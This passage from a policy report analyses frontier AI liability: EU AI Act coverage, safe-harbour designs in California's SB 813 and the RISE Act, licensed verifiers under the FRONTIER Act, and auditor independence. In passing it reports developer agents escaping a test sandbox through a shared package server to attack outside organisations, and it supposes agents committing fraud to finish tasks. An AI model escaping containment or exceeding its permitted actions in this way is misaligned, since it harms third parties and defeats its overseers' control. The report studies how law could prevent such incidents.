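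Under either version, a developer that ran tests in a badly built sandbox would not break the Act until something escaped and did damage in Europe. As under negligence law, the engineer would learn what the duty required only after the accident. The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU, so whether the Act was broken may depend on which organisations the agents attacked.

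Two arguments for coverage are better. First, Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, so the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that OpenAI had assessed those risks badly. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar argument. Second, the guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI's research prototype came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the prototype was part of a model on the market. It would be harder to argue that a prototype from a new run was covered. The Commission could have settled the question of coverage in its 2025 guidelines far more easily than in a contested case.

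### Whether the office can check, and whether signatories comply

Benifei also doubts that the AI Office has enough staff. Estimates of its size range from about 125 to 140, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 worked on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the office expanding by 38 people as enforcement began. Lawfare cites the policy group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

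Limited access to models can be as much of an obstacle as limited staffing. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

Evidence on whether signatories follow the code is very thin. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading companies' commitments and practices with the code's third draft. The comparison can help show which measures were already familiar in the industry, but it can't show compliance with the final code, because it used an earlier draft and appeared the day after the final version.

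No public audit of signatories against the final code appears to exist. The AI Office is best placed to carry one out because signatories must give it their frameworks and model reports with almost no redactions, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only summaries. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make them apply the code consistently. The office could publish anonymised findings on where signatories fall short, which would show other developers how it interprets the code without exposing any company's secrets.

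## Drafting a safe harbour

A developer can follow the EU code, or its own published framework, and still lose a private lawsuit. A safe harbour can protect developers that meet its conditions from that liability. SB 53 already has a narrow safe harbour for developers that report incidents under a designated federal document.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have defeated most injury claims over AI models that a private body had certified. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, legislators had reduced this safe harbour to little more than a sentence about evidence.

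Anyone drafting a safe harbour has to decide what conduct earns protection, which claims the protection covers, how strong it is, what forfeits it and when it ends.

### Ball's proposal

SB 813's sponsor was Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit. Dean Ball, who also argued for regulating companies instead of models, helped come up with the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out the exchange:

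1. The government authorises private bodies to oversee frontier developers, and supervises those bodies.
2. A developer chooses whether to join. If it does, a private body checks that it meets a "heightened standard of care".
3. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He wants the government to authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He takes no position on which approach is best and would rather test them against one another.

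Because the bodies compete, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", and the government would authorise and oversee every body. Joining is voluntary, so the scheme also has to appeal to developers more than ordinary law does. Those that stay out would face negligence claims as before.

Oversight would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball would encourage work such as checking training data for security weaknesses, watching for illicit requests and giving the government early access for national security tests. A private body could also pass safety findings between competitors, who might breach antitrust law by sharing them directly.

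Ball limits the protection to tort law because the scheme mainly addresses the most serious harms, which he describes as physical harm and loss of personal or digital property. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. A legislature could add algorithmic bias to the private bodies' work, but Ball would then want matching protection from civil rights claims. He leaves out self-driving cars, robots and drones because he tentatively thinks existing law suits them.

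The proposed safe harbour covers only misuse. If a criminal used a participating developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. If the developer's own agents escaped from a test and did the same damage, the hospital could still sue, because no customer would have misused the model. This distinction is sensible because a developer has much more control over its own sandbox than over its customers. But a statute based on this proposal would need to specify whether it is misuse when a customer gives an agent a lawful task and the agent commits fraud to complete it.

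### What conduct earns protection

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, protection depended on a certificate from a private body designated by the attorney general. The bill called these bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations, or IVOs in later versions. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to systems outside the company. The attorney general could not modify a plan.

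SB 813 let the certifier decide what the duty required. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" lacked objective criteria. This was a fair criticism of the text, but a developer would have learned the certifier's requirements before relying on a certificate.

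The committee also could not tell whether certifiers would approve developers or their products. In April 2025, McNerney agreed to limit certificates to specific models and applications. That clarified what a certificate covered, but a court could learn little from a finished model's certificate about the sandbox in which the developer tests its next model.

A safe harbour can instead reward disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers only if they published a model card, which describes how they trained and tested the model, and a specification of its intended behaviour, and documented its known limits and failures. A court can easily check whether a developer has published the documents, but the bill shares a weakness with the state framework laws, because a developer that accurately described a dangerous model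 would still qualify.

To be protected under Ohio's 2018 data-breach law, a company needs a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company can look up the required measures in advance, but a court still decides whether its programme reasonably conforms.

Any condition for safe harbour protection should concern the risk that caused the injury. SB 813 let a certifier design its plan for one segment of the AI market but, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, did not stop it from approving products in other segments. A certifier with expertise in children's chatbots could have certified a model capable of advanced hacking, and the certificate would have protected the model's developer against a claim over a cyberattack. A clause limiting protection to harms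 the certifier assessed could prevent this.

### Which claims it covers

SB 813's safe harbour initially covered claims for personal injury and property damage against any defendant. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the software's developer or the company.

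That result is hard to defend, even for someone who supports Ball's exchange, because nobody had examined the fleet owner's decision. The certifier had examined only the developer's work. The April amendments removed this flaw by limiting protection to developers.

A safe harbour can also conflict with rights the legislature creates in other laws. California was then considering SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots that would give injured people a right to sue. The committee pointed out that SB 813 would have blocked some of those suits. A drafter who wants to keep such rights has to list them as exceptions.

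The RISE Act, which Congress has not passed, is both narrower and stronger. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. The theory is that a trained person can catch the model's mistakes before they reach the client, provided the developer has disclosed enough. No such person is there to stop an escaped agent from reaching a hospital's servers, so the bill would not help the engineer designing a sandbox.

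Neither SB 813 nor the RISE Act was written mainly to limit government fines. A developer protected from injury claims could still face a penalty for breaking its SB 53 framework, unless the legislature extended the safe harbour to public enforcement.

### How strong it is

The main forms differ in what a claimant has to overcome.

| Form | What happens in court | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The claim fails even if the developer was careless | RISE Act |
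| Affirmative defence | The developer must prove that it met the conditions; if it does, the claim fails | SB 813 in March 2025; Ohio's data-breach law |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer took care until the claimant produces enough evidence against it | SB 813 in May 2025 |
| Evidence only | The judge or jury weighs compliance with everything else | SB 813 as enacted |

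A provision's legal label can be misleading about how much protection it gives. SB 813's first version was formally an affirmative defence, but the developer only had to prove that a certificate existed when the injury happened, so the Senate committee described the effect as "near total immunity". Ohio's defence is harder to use because the company has to prove that its security programme met the standard.

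Presumptions vary just as much. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate under the bill's May version would have created a presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care. A claimant could have overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

SB 813's presumption may have given developers only weak protection. A claimant in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. California's evidence law recognises two kinds of presumption. One disappears once the other side produces enough contrary evidence to support a finding, while the other requires that side to prove the contrary. The bill's wording looks closer to the first kind. If so, a claimant with enough evidence to win an ordinary negligence case would also have enough to remove the presumption.

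A drafter who wants a stronger presumption could require "clear and convincing" evidence to rebut it, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply. The drafter could also limit the grounds for rebuttal. A Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. The claimant can rebut this by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. Under a similar rule for AI, a claimant would have to show that the certifier's standard was inadequate or that the developer had misled the certifier.

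The California Senate Appropriations Committee warned that SB 813's presumption might encourage new claims and make trials more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 per eight-hour court day. More complex trials are plausible, since the parties would argue about the certificate as well as the accident. New claims seem less likely, because the presumption favours defendants.

### What compliance is worth without a safe harbour

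The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, follows the ordinary rule that compliance with a statute is only evidence of care. A regulation usually sets a minimum, and regulators may not have foreseen the facts of a particular accident. But a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids.

Legislatures sometimes make regulatory compliance decisive in lawsuits. In 1995 Michigan gave drug makers a nearly complete defence for medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The state repealed the defence in 2023.

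Federal law can have the same effect by displacing state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient could not bring state-law claims over the design and labelling of a heart catheter that the FDA had approved after detailed review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who lost her arm sue over a drug label that the FDA had also approved. The medical device statute expressly displaced differing state requirements, while the drug statute had no equivalent clause for such claims. A developer should therefore not assume that a regulator's approval protects it in court, however thorough the review, unless the legislature has said so.

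Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, used the ordinary rule to argue against SB 813. The group said a developer could already show the court that it had followed a certifier's good standards, and it saw no reason why injured people should lose their claims if the standards were poor.

The argument is strong on fairness, but developers could still complain about uncertainty, because a jury would decide whether the standards were good enough.

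### What forfeits protection

The first version of SB 813 made an exception to its safe harbour only for intentional misconduct. A coalition of California advocacy groups objected that a developer could "recklessly cut corners" and keep its protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warned that companies using certified products would have a reason not to look for dangers, because anything they learned might help to prove intent.

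A better forfeiture clause would remove that advantage. It could end protection if a developer:

- hid relevant information from the certifier;
- changed the model or its safeguards materially without telling the certifier;
- received a specific warning of danger and did not act within a reasonable time.

Under Utah's 2021 data-breach law, a company loses its defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A similar clause would have shifted the argument over OpenAI's July incident towards what staff learned from the warning signs in late May and the alert on 27 June.

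Even this clause can reward ignorance, since a developer without monitors gets fewer warnings. The conditions for protection should therefore include monitoring.

The drafter must also decide who can find that a developer has forfeited its protection. Michigan's law protecting drug companies from liability had an exception for companies that misled the FDA. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that claimants could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found the fraud, because federal law did not let state courts make that finding. Claimants could therefore lose because the FDA had never investigated. An AI statute could avoid this by letting courts decide whether a developer misled its certifier.

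### When protection ends

Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, protection depended on whether the model held a certificate "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". That test gives strange results when a certificate starts or ends between the careless act and the harm.

Suppose a developer tests a model badly in January, obtains a certificate in March, and a flaw the tests missed injures someone in April. The certificate would have protected the developer even though no certifier had approved the January tests. Now suppose the developer followed all the certifier's requirements when it released another model, but the certificate expired a month before that model injured someone. The developer would have had no protection for conduct the certifier had approved.

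It would make more sense to require the developer to have held a valid certificate at the time of the conduct the claimant complains about. Developers still control many models after release, so they should also need a valid certificate for their continuing decisions, such as whether to leave a dangerous feature switched on.

The advocacy coalition raised a related objection, using a hypothetical case in which a certified, armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would keep its protection even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate, or the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier. A statute can let officials suspend protection during such proceedings, while giving the developer a quick appeal.

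Models and standards also change after certification. SB 813 required certifiers to plan how long certificates would last and which technical updates would require a new certificate. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt to changes in a recognised cybersecurity framework before they lose their defence. A year may suit office networks but is long for a standard on AI agents. A safe harbour statute could let the certifier set a shorter period for urgent changes.

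### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

| Date | Effect of certification or audit on an injury claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | The bill contains no liability protection |
| July 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |
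| September 2026 | The law keeps that provision, with slightly different wording |

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a presumption in response to the Judiciary Committee's analysis. The analysis argued that certified developers would have little financial reason to do more than the minimum. It also warned that certifiers might lower their standards to attract clients, since the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. The committee then passed the bill 10–0.

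The bill stalled anyway when the Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May 2025 with the presumption still in the text, according to Plural Policy. In October, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection.

The presumption was gone by January. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the change in the official digests, where a state commission replaces the attorney general and the paragraph about reasonable care no longer appears. Legilist's *SB 813* (2026) also does not mention a presumption in its summary of the version that passed the Senate.

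None of the committee analyses explains this second change. Freedman told Axios that the new version would draw on input from a variety of groups, which suggests negotiation, and the lists of opponents fit that explanation. Consumer Attorneys of California and three groups that had attacked the liability shield opposed the bill in 2025, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still listed them as opponents in January. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed none of them as opponents. They may have dropped their opposition because the shield had been removed, although other parts of the bill had changed too.

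TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the version of the bill that offered near-immunity. In January, after that protection was removed, it complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), performing an audit under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a case alleging that an AI system caused harm. Amendments in July added this provision, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed them only to further feedback from stakeholders.

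Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the clause's exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to performing an audit and does not mention the result. A developer could cite an audit that found good controls, but a claimant could probably also cite one that found them to be bad. Courts would normally treat such audits as relevant anyway, so the clause may change very little.

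Another provision, which could matter more to developers, is that the Act does not create liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard under it. This makes it harder for a claimant to argue that departing from a voluntary standard automatically breaks the law. The provision applies to every developer, even those that never commission an audit, so it gives nobody a reason to join the voluntary scheme for designating IVOs.

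### How protection changes a developer's incentives

The Senate committee's main worry is that legal protection could lead developers to leave out worthwhile precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and prevents expected harm of 10. Without protection, claimants would win with probability 0.6, so the precaution saves the developer 6 in expected liability, and the developer adds it. If a presumption lowers that probability to 0.3, the precaution saves only 3, which is less than it costs, so the developer leaves it out. Immunity would reduce the saving to zero.

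In each case the precaution prevents 10 of harm and costs 4, so society gains 6. Protection makes the developer less likely to take the precaution because the developer no longer pays for enough of the harm.

Supporters can reply that the comparison assumes a developer that is already careful. Protection may attract others that would do far less on safety without it. Freedman told Axios that certification would leave some risk but less than "the industry standard".

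To test that reply, suppose expected harm is 50 before any precautions. Certification requires a package of measures that costs 20 and reduces expected harm by 30. The package does not include the extra precaution, which has the same cost and benefit as before. Certification reduces a claimant's chance of winning to 0.3.

Company C expects claimants to win with probability 0.6 if it has no certificate. Company D expects 0.8, perhaps because it keeps better records that claimants could use.

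| Developer | What it does | Its expected cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| C without a safe harbour | Extra precaution only | 28 | 44 |
| C with a certificate | Package only | 26 | 40 |
| D without a safe harbour | Package and extra precaution | 32 | 34 |
| D with a certificate | Package only | 26 | 40 |
| C or D if the certificate requires both | Package and extra precaution | 27 | **34** |

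Both companies choose to join. Society gains 4 when C adopts the package and loses 6 when D drops the extra precaution, so with these figures the safe harbour helps only if more than 60% of developers resemble C.

Adding the extra precaution to the safe harbour's conditions solves the problem, because both companies would still join and the cost to society would fall to 34. But the certifier has to know about the precaution. If D's engineers invented it last month, they may be the only people who know about it, and the safe harbour gives D less reason to use the precaution.

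Weakening the protection does not necessarily help. C joins only if certification cuts the claimant's chance of winning to below 0.4, and below that level the extra precaution costs more than it saves. So in this example, protection strong enough to attract C also removes C's reason to do more than the certificate requires. Protection as weak as California's audit clause might attract nobody.

### What evidence would decide between them

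A regulator would need to know what each developer did before and after it joined. It could require every applicant to list its safety measures and spending, including measures the certificate does not require, and then collect the same information each year. The supporters would be right if the companies that joined had been doing little and kept their other precautions. If careful companies joined and then cut everything outside the certificate, the committee's worry would be justified.

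Comparing accidents at certified and uncertified developers could mislead regulators. The most careful developers may get certified first, which would make the scheme look effective even if it changed nothing. Comparing states would also be difficult because the largest developers use the same models throughout the country.

The May 2025 version of SB 813 required certifiers to publish combined assessment results and report any remedies they prescribed. Those reports might have shown whether certification made developers fix problems, but not what developers stopped doing, because the bill did not require a record of their earlier practices.

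State data-breach laws should be a useful comparison. Ohio and Utah give complying companies a defence, while Connecticut protects them only from punitive damages. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of these laws on security spending or the number of breaches. Researchers could compare similar companies before and after each state acted, although many breaches affect customers in several states.

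Evidence from other fields is mixed. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied US military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for malpractice but their family members could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that doctors who fear lawsuits may provide some care that does little good. A developer facing an unclear standard might similarly take precautions that do little to improve safety.

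Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, examined a 1994 federal law that ended most claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after the protection began, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. That finding does not transfer well to catastrophic AI risk, because a hospital's patients can do almost nothing to protect themselves from another company's escaped agents, while a pilot can inspect an aircraft or stay on the ground in bad weather.

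The closest comparison may be protection for doctors who follow approved guidelines. In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed past malpractice claims in Oregon. They concluded that such protection would have changed the outcome of very few claims, but could have benefited patients if it persuaded more doctors to follow the guidelines. This supports Ball's hope that offering protection can improve conduct. However, the study estimated what might have happened, and medicine has far more tested guidelines than frontier AI.

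### Who would offer a safe harbour

In an article republished on a California State Senate website, Ball called a federal standard that shields developers from most legal liability the industry's "lowest-hanging fruit". OpenAI states as a principle that there should be no blanket safe harbour. This leaves room for a limited one, so its position depends on which claims and conditions it would accept.

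ARI rejects any safe harbour. Its blueprint would make the minimum safety standards compulsory, so the government would not need to offer developers protection in return for joining. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted model liability bills for legislatures from the claimants' perspective.

The California coalition made the same argument as ARI about compulsory rules, and it is hard to rebut where a legislature has the votes to impose a duty. Offering protection makes more sense if only a voluntary scheme can pass, but even then a legislature could try other rewards first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that certification might attract developers simply by earning the trust of customers and government buyers. A state could strengthen that reward by preferring certified models when it buys AI systems, and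 injured people would still be free to sue.

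## Licensing private bodies to judge whether safeguards are adequate

SB 813 first tried to attract developers to private certification by protecting them from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would instead require the largest developers to hire a private assessor and offer them no protection in return. These assessors, called IVOs, would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, a judgment the state framework laws leave to the developer.

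### Regulatory markets

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites their proposal as a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. A regulatory market works roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
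2. Private bodies apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve it.
3. Each company in scope must hire a licensed body and meet its requirements.
4. The licensed bodies compete for clients, and the government withdraws the licence of any body whose clients miss the outcome.

Officials then need to know how to measure the outcome, but not how to achieve it. A private body could also accept a cheaper and equally safe sandbox without waiting for anyone to amend a rule.

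The scheme works best when officials can observe the outcome often. A regulator of self-driving cars can compare private bodies by their clients' crashes per million miles. Regulators can't compare IVOs by counting AI catastrophes, because the count may stay at zero for years whether the IVOs are good or bad, so the FRONTIER Act calls for a forecast from them instead.

### Getting and keeping a licence

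Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant for a licence would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan. The plan has to set out:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to assess a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it;
- how it will keep its methods up to date;
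- its staff's technical qualifications, and any subcontractors.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. Licensing saves officials from inspecting every developer, but they still have to understand safeguards well enough to judge the plan. For example, they need their own view of what good isolation looks like to conclude that a plan for assessing it is adequate.

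Each very large developer would then hire a licensed IVO of its choice. The IVO would assess both the models the developer releases and those it uses only internally, and would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan was misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan, that it was no longer independent, that its methods were obsolete, or that it had broken its other duties. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO verified failed to reach an acceptable level of mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

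This exception gives an IVO a good reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage very long lists of recommendations, since each one protects the IVO if something goes wrong later.

An IVO would face little other risk. The bill would make it immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the claimant proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A hospital that lost only data and money in a catastrophic cyberattack could not sue the IVO, however careless the assessment had been.

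### What happens after an assessment

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously | At least every six months |
| The developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations | 14 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate | 7 days after the developer's answer |
| The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
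| The IVO reports that an earlier finding no longer holds | 7 days after it reaches that conclusion |
| The IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after it identifies the risk |

Sending the report to both recipients at once makes it harder for a developer to negotiate the findings before officials see them.

Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's agents share credentials during cyber evaluations, and recommends separate credentials. The developer replies that it will make the change next year. The IVO calls this reply inadequate, and the developer files and publishes everything on time.

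The developer would apparently owe no penalty for inadequate safeguards. In this part of the bill, the fines for very large developers cover only procedural failures, such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or missing a filing. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but that would only produce another report. A finding of inadequacy could still embarrass the developer, and a claimant in a negligence case would show it to the jury.

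The government would need an emergency order to force a change, and the 72-hour referral is meant to prompt one. An IVO must refer a model whose shortcomings pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition could cover almost any serious failure that exists today, but an IVO that gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would refer very few. One IVO could therefore make an emergency referral over shared credentials while another let the same problem wait until next year's budget.

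The scheme would have started slowly. If the bill had become law on 1 July 2027 and the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO on 28 December 2027, the day the licensing rules were due, developers would have had until 28 December 2028 to hire one. The first report could then have arrived as late as June 2029.

### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as the benchmark for IVO assessments. A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO has to consider the probability and size of both.

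Suppose two IVOs, A and B, honestly assess the same model on the same evidence. Both expect it to bring $50 billion a year in benefits and estimate that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and B puts it at 1 in 100.

| | IVO A | IVO B | IVO C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits a year | $50 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Probability of catastrophe a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
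| Expected harm a year | $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Result | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

It would take a long time to learn from experience whether A or B was right. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for A, because the chance of that is about 99% if A is right and 90% if B is right.

IVO C agrees with A about the danger. But customers could get most of the same benefits from a competitor's model, so C counts only the extra $5 billion and fails the model. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what other models already provide.

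Even if every IVO agreed on the numbers, the benchmark could also pass a model that lacks a worthwhile safeguard. A model with $50 billion in benefits and $45 billion in expected harm would pass, even if a $1 billion safeguard would reduce the expected harm to $5 billion and leave society $39 billion better off. A jury might still find the developer careless for omitting that safeguard.

The benchmark also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful. A developer whose model fails could pass by adding profitable features without improving the safeguards. A better test would require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs, and would cap the remaining risk.

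### Whether the duty has been settled

A developer that already has an independent verification organization (IVO) has much of its safety duty settled before enforcement begins. It gets specific recommendations at least twice a year and learns within weeks whether its response is good enough. An engineer designing a sandbox can learn far less from negligence law. But the engineer may not get much help from the IVO before building the sandbox, since an IVO that advised on the design would later have to assess its own advice.

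For everybody else, the bill mostly delegates the decision. Congress would tell the Under Secretary to ensure an acceptable level of mitigation, and the Under Secretary would license IVOs to judge whether a developer's mitigation is acceptable. Each IVO would use its own estimates, so developers with identical sandboxes could receive opposite verdicts. The licensing provisions don't require an IVO to publish its plan, so the public might never know how the IVOs differ, and a developer might not know in advance.

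The Under Secretary could reduce this problem through the rules the bill requires on minimum requirements for assessments. Those rules could specify how to count benefits, what value to put on a death, and how to treat a wide range of probabilities. For example, they could require an IVO to report the result at both ends of the range. The regulator would then have settled the most contentious part of the duty in public, and IVOs would apply its decisions.

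### California's voluntary scheme

California has enacted a licensing scheme with no benchmark, through SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. According to the text in GovBuddy, SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems, has expert staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

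Under the Act, developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. The Act also does not define an acceptable level of risk. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a more ambitious earlier version, in which a commission would have published two standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and an advanced one for developers that went substantially further. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The final Act does not include the commission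 or either standard.

AB 1405 regulates the wider group of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the Act covers, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

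The register therefore opens a year after the deadline for the IVO criteria. Its independence rules also became weaker during drafting. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

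The two laws may still help to create an AI auditing profession. The Assembly committee counted several California bills, including SB 53, that had lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and it found no enacted state mandate for AI audits. Trade groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors had no agreed standards or professional discipline. But auditors have little reason to set up a business until someone has to hire them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Illinois's compliance audits, which begin in 2028, could give California's auditors some of their first clients among frontier AI developers.

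### Google's industry regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a single private regulator called the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). The industry would pay for it and a federal agency would supervise it. Google bases the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and FARO could pay market salaries, which government agencies usually can't.

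The FARO would begin with procedural audits. Each developer would publish a framework, and an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors would check models against them.

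The order is reasonable, because an auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises before anyone has agreed on what good practice is. But Google sets no date for the second stage. If the companies that fund the FARO and sit on its board are slow to agree on standards, the procedural stage could last indefinitely, and a developer with a vague framework would keep passing audits. A statute could give the FARO a deadline for each subject and let the supervising agency write the standard if the FARO missed the deadline.

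Google would also restrict what auditors see and what they can tell others. Auditors would receive "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. These limits would protect trade secrets and security information. However, an auditor who read only the model card would probably not have found the shared package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs could have asked to inspect that server.

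### Verifiers who please their clients

The race to the bottom that Ball wanted to prevent could happen here too, because the company under examination normally chooses and pays its examiner. In a market with four very large developers and two IVOs, an IVO that lost one client after a critical report could lose half its income.

The bill leaves most of this problem to the Under Secretary. It sets independence rules for compliance auditors, but for IVOs it only requires regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, without specifying their contents. It contains no rule against replacing an IVO after a bad report.

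The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. The law already required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers left about half the plants under the existing system and randomly selected the rest for a new one, which changed several things:

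- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent staff visited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at about 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

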